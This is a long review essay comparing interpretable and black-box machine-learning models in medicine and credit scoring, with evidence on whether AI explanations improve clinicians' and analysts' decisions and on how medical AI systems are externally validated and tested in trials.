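Rudin says in a slide presentation that the 2HELPS2B score is just as accurate as black-box models. Struck and colleagues compared the score's predictions only with what happened to the patients, so they didn't test that claim. The score also leaves the hardest work to a specialist, who has to recognise the patterns in the recording before anyone can add up the points. A neural network could start from the raw signal.

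### Rules, trees and curves

The three-rule alternative to COMPAS is a rule list, which a person reads from the top until one rule applies. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

A sparse decision tree is similar but branches. CART, a standard method from 1984, chooses one question at a time, so an early question that looks good can keep it from finding the best tree. Newer programs look for the tree that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each end point. If the penalty is 0.01, the tree gets an extra end point only if that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. According to Rudin, these programs can find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Comparing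 CART with a modern neural network is therefore a poor test of what readable models can do.

Additive models give each input its own curve:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability p, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The number b is the starting point for an average case, and each curve f raises or lowers the risk depending on the value of one input. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

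In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a readable model to predict deaths from pneumonia. It starts with a score of roughly −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35 to the score, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else raises or lowers the risk, an 86-year-old with that fever scores at least −0.85, a risk of about 30% or more. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27, so a 40-year-old with the same fever has a risk of about 19% or more.

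The age curve is flat until 50, climbs slowly until 66, climbs fast until 90 and then levels off. A straight line can't follow that shape, so logistic regression is often a weak example of a readable model. Additive models can also include a few pairs of inputs, each shown as a heat map. In the pneumonia model, for instance, the heat map for age and cancer shows that cancer raised the risk most for the youngest adults.

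The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a popular program for building these models. It learns each curve through many small corrections. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that the EBM keeps them small so that the order in which it handles the inputs hardly matters.

### The pneumonia model

Researchers first found the asthma error in the mid-1990s, while trying to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Their neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But they found the error through a less accurate program that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

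The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have fixed that one error, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have done well in the data because they received more aggressive treatment. So the team chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it was less accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Their additive model with pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, 0.849 for another tree ensemble and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so they were probably about as accurate as the additive model or slightly better.

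The additive model learned the asthma pattern again, but this time anyone could see it in the curves. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, probably for the same reason. The 1990s team had missed both. A doctor can set such a term to zero or redraw it so that, for example, asthma raises the predicted risk.

These repairs would probably make the model look worse in tests. Patients with asthma did die less often at these hospitals, so a model that keeps the error scores better on the same hospitals' records. Comparing AUCs therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of a readable model, which is that people can correct it. The repairs also take judgment. Nobody has data on how patients with asthma would fare without the extra care, so a doctor who redraws the curve has to estimate it.

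### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, ran a public competition in explainable machine learning. It supplied about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 inputs. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. They were supposed to build a black box and then explain it, but one team submitted a readable model and won a recognition award.

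*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes this model. It sorts the inputs into groups, gives each group its own small risk score and then combines the scores. Where risk should only fall as an input rises, the model lowers the points in steps and never raises them. For example, higher numbers are better on an input called the "external risk estimate". A value below 64 adds 1.80 to its group's score, 64 to 70 adds 1.02, 71 to 75 adds 0.27, 76 to 80 subtracts 0.33, and 81 or more subtracts 1.09.

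Rudin, who was on the team, writes that readable models and black boxes with explanations performed equally well on this data. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the same company, reported in 2001 that his large scorecard did slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this result was an exception.

These results show that a readable credit model can be competitive. But 10,000 applications is a small dataset for a lender, and complex models tend to gain more from additional data. FICO also included only applicants at risk of default, so the results might not hold for everyone who applies for a loan.

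### Recent comparisons

Larger benchmarks mostly support the claim for additive models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. On the 24 real datasets, EBM had an average AUC of 0.9080, against 0.9094 for LightGBM, a widely used tree ensemble. EBM came first on the 16 artificial datasets.

In the same paper, two much shorter models trailed EBM and the tree ensembles by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points (hundredths) on average. The EBM models were much longer, averaging 2,278 on the paper's measure of complexity across the real datasets.

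*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, predicted quantities best. Methods that explicitly aimed for models with few parts took significantly longer to train, which partly explains why developers with a deadline may prefer a black box.

A readable model can also predict poorly if it is the wrong type for the data. *XNNTab* (2025) scored models by macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost, a tree ensemble, 0.942. On another, the tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. The paper's own network, which the paper counts as fully interpretable, came close to XGBoost on that second dataset, with 0.634. But the network builds its own intermediate features, so people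 still have to work out what those mean.

Foundation models for tables are a newer black-box competitor. Developers train them in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new one with little or no further training. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which pairs of inputs an additive model should include. With four such pairs, EBM ranked above XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets. The paper describes this as narrowing the gap with black boxes, which implies that the best black boxes still predict better. Rudin does not object to using a black box this way, to learn about the data before building a readable model.

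In some comparisons, the black box does predict clearly better. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. New predictors built from the black box's explanations lost little accuracy, and the paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations can be a good combination. This seriously challenges Rudin's first step, because it suggests that an imperfect explanation can still capture most of what a model has learned. It doesn't show that the explanation is right about a particular applicant.

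### A loan dataset where the neural network won

The gap in AUC was much larger in a study of lending than in these benchmarks. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, and 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792.

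Because the AUC is a share of correctly ranked pairs, each gap translates into a number of pairs per 1,000.

| Comparison | Readable model | Black box | Extra pairs per 1,000 the black box gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths, Caruana and colleagues | Additive with pairs, 0.858 | Tree ensemble, 0.849 | −8 |
| Hospital readmission, Caruana and colleagues | Additive with pairs, 0.783 | Tree ensemble, 0.784 | 0 |
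| 24 real datasets, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* | EBM, 0.908 | LightGBM, 0.909 | 1 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | Additive, 0.900 | Unnamed black box, 0.917 | 17 |
| Loan defaults, Alcarva | Logistic regression, 0.734 | Neural network, 0.792 | 58 |

Alcarva's result matters to any lender that still uses logistic regression, because 58 more correct pairs in 1,000 could be worth a lot of money. But the study's interpretable benchmark was logistic regression, one of the weaker readable models, so the study doesn't show that the lender needed a black box. In the readmission data, switching from logistic regression to an additive model with pairs raised the AUC by 0.031. The same gain on the lender's data would close about half the gap and leave the neural network ahead by 0.027, but nobody can know whether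 the additive model would achieve it without fitting it to that data.

The study also shows that a readable model isn't necessarily fair. With logistic regression, a disadvantaged group got favourable decisions 0.67 times as often as other applicants, even though the model didn't use any sensitive characteristics. With the neural network, the ratio was 0.58. A correction during training raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, so the corrected model was both fairer by this measure and more accurate than the plain logistic regression.

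### Images

Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a useful scorecard for pixels. The argument from randomness is also weaker for images, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas a borrower with a given credit file may or may not default. Medical scans probably fall in between, because a fracture is usually visible, but two shadows can look alike when only one is cancer.

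Prototype networks try to make part of the calculation readable. An ordinary network first processes the image, and an added layer compares patches of it with prototypes, which are patches of training images that the network has selected as typical of each class. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the similarities:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ is how closely some patch of the new image resembles the first prototype, and w₁ is how much that prototype counts. In Rudin's example, the network identifies a clay-colored sparrow by comparing its head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in earlier images. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

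Unlike a saliency map, these comparisons are part of how the network reaches its answer. A radiologist reviewing a suspicious scan could look at the earlier case and disagree that the two shadows are alike. But only the last step is fully readable. The network calculates similarity in earlier layers that people can't read, so the radiologist might assume it matched two patches by shape when it matched them by brightness.

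Concept whitening, another method from Rudin's group, reorganises a neural network layer so that each direction in it corresponds to a named concept. Rudin's slides report that networks using it are about as accurate as standard ones. The slides also show that a concept's label can be misleading, because in an early layer one picture scored highly for "bed" mainly because it had warm colours.

In 2021, Barnett and colleagues published a case-based interpretable network that classifies breast masses in mammograms. Masses are a relatively favourable case because radiologists already have words for what they see. A readable model is harder to build when experts can't name the features that matter, and success with birds or breast masses doesn't show that one is possible for every kind of scan.

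### Are these models really readable?

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) compares three ways to deal with opaque models in medicine: post-hoc explanations, proof of reliability, and models that are interpretable by design. Grote finds the last most promising for making sure that a model works on other patients and for helping clinicians make good decisions with it. But even a model with a readable form can mislead people.

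A readable model's inputs may not mean what they seem to. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because staff had entered zero for anyone whose rate was normal or unmeasured. The FICO model's most opaque input is probably the external risk estimate, which, judging by its name, is the output of another model. A refused applicant could follow every step of the calculation and still not know why that estimate was low. Rudin could reply that readable models at least make such problems visible, and Caruana and colleagues did notice the heart-rate coding because the curve looked strange. But seeing that an opaque input matters doesn't explain it, so a lender would have to leave it out or explain it separately.

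Size is a bigger difficulty. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has 4,456 terms. They recommend sorting the terms by how much each adds to a patient's risk, and say that often fewer than 100 matter for one patient. That is still far more than anyone can hold in mind, and a validator has to judge all 4,456. Rudin considers a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, a standard that would exclude this model and probably most of the EBMs in the benchmarks.

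Rudin argues that a large model's decisions can still have short explanations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of 200 conditions, such as having four bad debts, or having both a short credit history and one bad debt. A refused applicant needs to see only the condition they met. Such explanations work well for applicants, but not for a regulator who wants to know whether the 200 conditions are fair as a whole.

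*No silver bullet* finds that even small trees can give redundant reasons for a decision. For example, a tree might first test whether income is above £30,000 and then, on both branches, refuse anyone with a recent default. A low earner with a default could read the path as "low income and a recent default", although the default alone was enough. A lender that copied both reasons into its notice would mislead the applicant. Readable models therefore sometimes need an explanation tool too, and the paper shows that software can quickly remove redundant reasons from explanations of trees and rule lists. Unlike with a black box, anyone can check the result against the tree.

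Other critics reject the demand for readable models where a black box would do more good. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that readable models cannot solve many real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable models, describes two hypothetical warning systems for cardiac arrest. One uses five measurements and catches 75% of arrests. The other uses hundreds in ways nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%, which would give staff a chance to save ten more people for every 100 arrests.

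The paper first replies that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable model. A fair comparison would also have to count each system's false alarms, because either could catch more cardiac arrests by sounding the alarm more often. If the black box still predicted better, Rudin's stricter rule would allow the hospital to use it, since the rule bans a black box only where a readable model performs equally well.

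## Do explanations help doctors and lenders decide better?

Experiments on doctors mostly find that AI advice improves their accuracy, but adding an explanation improves it little more. Explanations raise trust and confidence more reliably than accuracy, and they sometimes make people more willing to follow wrong advice. There is much less evidence from finance, though a 2026 experiment suggests a similar pattern.

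These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Trust is how much people say they believe the software, and confidence is how sure they are of their own decision. Over-reliance means accepting the software's advice when it is wrong.

The four can move in different directions. Suppose that software checks 100 scans for cancer and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a radiologist accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Each answer is yes or no, so rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one, and the radiologist gets 70 scans right. With explanations, the radiologist accepts 72 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and gets 77 scans right. Accuracy and trust have both risen, but some of the trust is unwarranted. Over-reliance has got worse, because the radiologist now accepts three-quarters of the wrong answers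 instead of half.

### Accuracy in diagnosis

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases of sudden breathing failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. About half, chosen at random, saw heat maps along with the AI's advice.

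Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). The clinicians worked first alone, then with the software's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Dermatologists had labelled the training images, so the software could name features they use themselves, such as white lines, and outline them on the picture. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tested a revised version on 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 2025).

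In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans.

| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing failure, Jabbour and colleagues | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
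| Melanoma, Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma, Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Lung lesions, radiologists | not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% |

In the first three experiments, the advice alone added 2.9 to 6.1 percentage points, and the explanation added at most 1.5 more. That extra gain was small enough to be due to chance in the neurosurgeon and 2024 melanoma experiments. It may also be due to chance in the breathing-failure experiment, because the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap heavily (0.5 to 5.2 points without heat maps and 2.0 to 6.9 with them).

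The other two experiments found gains that chance would rarely produce. In the 2025 melanoma test, the 2.8-point gain amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists, though 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. The dermatologists also saw the same images twice, first without the explanations and then with them, so practice may account for part of the gain. Chanda and colleagues think memory had little effect, because doctors in other studies were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before.

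They suggest that this version did better than the one from 2024 because the software was more accurate, it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, and the dermatologists had fewer other tasks to do. The earlier version also listed doubtful explanations.

The radiologists' result is harder to dismiss because one group worked with explanations and another without. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms, which could spare patients unnecessary further scans or biopsies.

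### When the advice is wrong

Regulators hope that explanations will help doctors notice a faulty model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by deliberately biasing some of the models. Each clinician saw three cases with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps meant to explain its advice marked irrelevant features, such as these patients' low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

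Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate. The biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when it came with heat maps. The improvement of about 2 points could be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have undone less than two-thirds of the loss in accuracy.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants to notice, because the maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. Most of the damage came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have. Few hospital generalists have training in reading heat maps, and radiologists might have done better. But a bright patch over a bone doesn't show that the model is reacting to age.

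In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians agreed with the software on 77.1% of images without explanations and 79.5% with them, a small but statistically significant rise. When the software was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This rise was larger, but it could be due to chance because there were fewer such images. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not prove, that explanations can lead clinicians to rely too much on the software.

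The type of explanation also matters. In 2022, 220 American doctors read eight chest X-rays each with advice from a simulated AI assistant, which was right about six of them and wrong about two. Some doctors saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, doctors with boxes got 92.8% of diagnoses right, compared with 85.3% for doctors with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

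Doctors who saw boxes also spent less time considering the advice and agreed with it faster, whether it was right or wrong. Every doctor saw one of the two types of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand, and a real system's boxes would probably be less precise.

### Trust without better judgement

In the 2024 melanoma experiment, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the software's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but barely changed their accuracy.

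Chanda and colleagues also checked whether clinicians trusted the software more when it displayed high certainty alongside its explanations. The average trust score was 6.95 when certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low. Trust should normally be lower for low-certainty answers, which are more likely to be wrong. Agreement with the diagnosis made a much bigger difference, as trust averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. People who trust software mainly because it confirms their own view are not protected when both are wrong.

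Eye tracking in the 2025 experiment suggests something similar. When dermatologists were shown explanations, their eyes came to rest an average of 22.7 times if they disagreed with the software and 16.7 times if they agreed. It is sensible that they looked harder when they disagreed, but an error they shared with the software would get less attention.

Much of the research only asks doctors whether they trust a system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, another systematic review, found seven studies on medical imaging. Explanations were associated with greater trust in four of them and made little or no difference in two, and the result of the other was unclear. In one survey of pathologists, 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. A hospital can't tell from such answers whether the extra trust was deserved, because a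 persuasive explanation of a bad model would also increase trust.

### Why explanations persuade

Two experiments on members of the public help explain these results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the software alone was more accurate than people working either with or without it. In one study of the risk of low blood oxygen, people alone had an AUC of 0.66, the software had 0.81 and the two together had 0.78. Under those conditions, anything that makes people defer to the software will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them judge any individual case.

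Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and software were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time, so the combination avoided some of the mistakes each made alone. Also highlighting the words behind the answer did not improve accuracy, which was 88%.

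That flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the software's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the software was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the software's mistakes on books were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

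When a person rather than the software wrote the explanations, participants were more likely to call the assistance useful (70% on the beer reviews, against 57% for those who saw only the software's answer and confidence), but they were no more accurate.

Readable models can have a similar effect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight inputs, and others saw only its predictions. The two-input and eight-input versions gave almost identical prices for the apartments in the test, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented on screen.

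People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs, although following them more closely would have made them more accurate. Participants also priced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and took no account of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

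Too much information seems to have been the cause. When people were told on screen that the apartment had an unusual layout, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another version, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A hospital could easily use both ideas, by having radiologists record a first impression before seeing the software's answer and by flagging patients unlike those in the training data.

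This result weakens the claim that readable models make errors visible, but more for quick decisions than for slow ones. The participants were lay people who spent moments on each apartment. Caruana's team found the asthma error by studying the whole pneumonia model at their own pace, which is closer to what a bank's validator does.

### Fraud analysts, loan officers and borrowers

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the most detailed finance experiment as part of a comparison of eight versions of SHAP. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including real card-style transactions, German Credit and FICO's home-equity loans. For each case, they saw the model's score, either alone or with a bar chart of SHAP values and a few written reasons, and decided whether the case was risky.

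None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. An analyst who would otherwise have felt strongly confident about 40% of cases would feel that way about roughly half. People found some versions clearer than others, but the usual technical measures of a good explanation, including faithfulness, didn't predict which ones.

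Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of over-reliance in these results. Greater confidence is not itself over-reliance, but an analyst who feels sure is less likely to ask for a second opinion. The study had only 37 participants, so its estimates of accuracy are imprecise and it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Most of the team works for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and has no obvious interest in finding that explanations don't help.

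Evidence about loan officers is scarcer. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on predicting loan defaults, and rescale its results so that people alone score 0 and the software alone scores 1. People who had the software's advice and explanations scored 0.68, much better than without help but worse than if they had accepted every prediction.

Loan officers may also find it harder than fraud analysts to learn when to trust a model. An analyst can phone the customer and find out the same day whether a payment was fraudulent, but a loan officer may have to wait years to see whether a borrower defaults.

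Little is known about whether the reasons in a notice help borrowers improve their position. The nearest evidence is an experiment on medical images with 118 people who weren't doctors, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Counterfactual images did better than LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. This gives some support to using counterfactuals with lay people, but the experiment didn't test whether explanations help anyone qualify for a mortgage.

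A lender could test whether counterfactuals help refused applicants by randomly assigning them to receive either an ordinary notice or one that adds a counterfactual. It could then compare how many in each group corrected an error in their credit file and how many qualified for credit a year later. Surveys of whether applicants liked the notice would be a poor substitute, because explanations can easily raise trust without improving anything else.

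### When an explanation makes the answer easy to check

Explanations seem most useful when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. One of the eight X-rays in the test with 220 doctors showed a broken rib. Among doctors who received the right advice, 64% of those given a box made the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those given a typical picture of another patient's broken rib for comparison. A broken rib is easy to overlook among two dozen ribs but fairly easy to confirm once the doctor knows where to look, which the comparison picture doesn't show.

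*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports on interviews with users of software that stages cancer, meaning it judges how far the cancer has spread. An explanation that marked individual lesions let users check each one and catch local mistakes, but it didn't help them judge how the software had combined the lesions into a stage. Users most trusted an explanation that followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort. An abstract diagram often reduced their trust.

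By contrast, the heat maps in the breathing-failure experiment gave clinicians little that they could check. A clinician who noticed that the model had relied on the wrong part of the image could use the map only as a reason to ignore the advice, and still had to work out the diagnosis from the symptoms, blood tests and X-ray.

An explanation can occasionally help even when the software's answer is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some tasks both they and the software were wrong at first, but people switched to the right answer after seeing the software's explanation, apparently because it prompted them to reconsider.

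In lending, this suggests that explanations can expose factual errors more easily than wrong predictions. If a notice cites a missed payment in March, the applicant or a loan officer can check it against a bank statement in a minute. Neither can check whether the missed payment makes this person likely to default. That check requires data on thousands of borrowers, so validators have to do it.

### From written cases to real work

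Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are written or pictured cases that people judge on a screen. Vignettes let researchers give everyone the same patient and control when the advice is wrong, which no hospital would allow with real patients. But the participants couldn't examine anyone, and nobody was harmed if they were careless, so the experiments could exaggerate over-reliance. Over-reliance could also be worse in real clinics, where tired doctors with a long queue have less time to question the software.

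The mix of cases is also artificial. Half of the AI advice in the breathing-failure experiment came from biased models, and half of the images in the 2025 melanoma test were melanomas, whereas most moles that dermatologists see are harmless. The average effect in such a test is therefore a poor guide to the average effect in practice. Based on the figures from Jabbour and colleagues, advice without heat maps would do more good than harm if fewer than about one in five cases received the biased output.

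Some experiments leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance. Such an experiment can show that explanations make people accept good advice, but it can't measure over-reliance. Only eight (16%) of the studies covered in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* had a low risk of bias.

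Short tests also miss what people learn over months. A radiologist who uses the same software every day may learn which heat maps to ignore, or may stop looking at them. Three-quarters of the 220 doctors who read chest X-rays were residents still in training, and they might respond differently after ten years of practice. To find out, hospitals would have to compare advice with and without explanations in routine care, and record what happens when the advice is wrong.

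## Can testing and monitoring justify trust in a system nobody can explain?

Explanations of a black-box model can misdescribe it, and in most experiments they have added little to doctors' accuracy. Some researchers therefore want hospitals to demand better testing of the models instead. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make a model trustworthy, transparent or less biased for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use.

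In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn of "ersatz understanding", in which a doctor reads a plausible reason generated by a second program and wrongly believes it reveals how the original model works. They also doubt that explanations help trace responsibility for a mistake, because a modern system may link several black boxes and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each. If regulators allowed only models that a simple explanation can approximate well, they might exclude the most accurate ones for images or genetic data.

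Their alternative resembles the way doctors rely on drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts keep scrutinising it. Durán and Jongsma defend reliable but opaque algorithms on similar grounds. The comparison holds only if somebody has done the testing, and Babic and colleagues point out that most AI devices reached the American market without a clinical trial. Their position would therefore require more of device makers than current practice does.

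### Testing a model somewhere else

External validation means testing a model on people and places other than those it was built on. Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, shows why this matters. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

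Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis. Of the 843 patients it did catch, just 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so it seldom alerted doctors to a case they hadn't already acted on.

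Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

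This version was a form of logistic regression, so complexity didn't cause its poor performance. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one problem may have been the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A score that rises after a doctor orders antibiotics partly reflects what the doctor already suspects. Someone reading the list of inputs might have noticed this, but it took a test to show how badly the model performed.

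Epic's second version is an ensemble of decision trees, which is harder to interpret than the first, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each retrained it, and it outperformed the first version at all four.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
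|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did worst at the two large referral hospitals, where patients are more complex and more of them develop sepsis after admission. A hospital therefore can't assume that a product that worked well elsewhere will work well on its own wards.

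### A randomised trial in breast screening

Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicted sepsis, but they didn't test whether using it saved lives. An accurate alarm does no good if staff ignore it or would have treated the patient anyway. A randomised trial can test whether the system saves lives by comparing patients treated with and without it.

The best example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that began in 2021. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked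 suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
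| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces the journal's announcement, nevertheless presents the 12% as a reduction. It also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

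The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is unlikely to be chance, but finding harmless cancers also raises this share. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have come to light more than two years later, and a few might never have harmed anyone. Reassuringly, the improvement appeared for invasive cancers but not for the less dangerous ones still confined to where they started.

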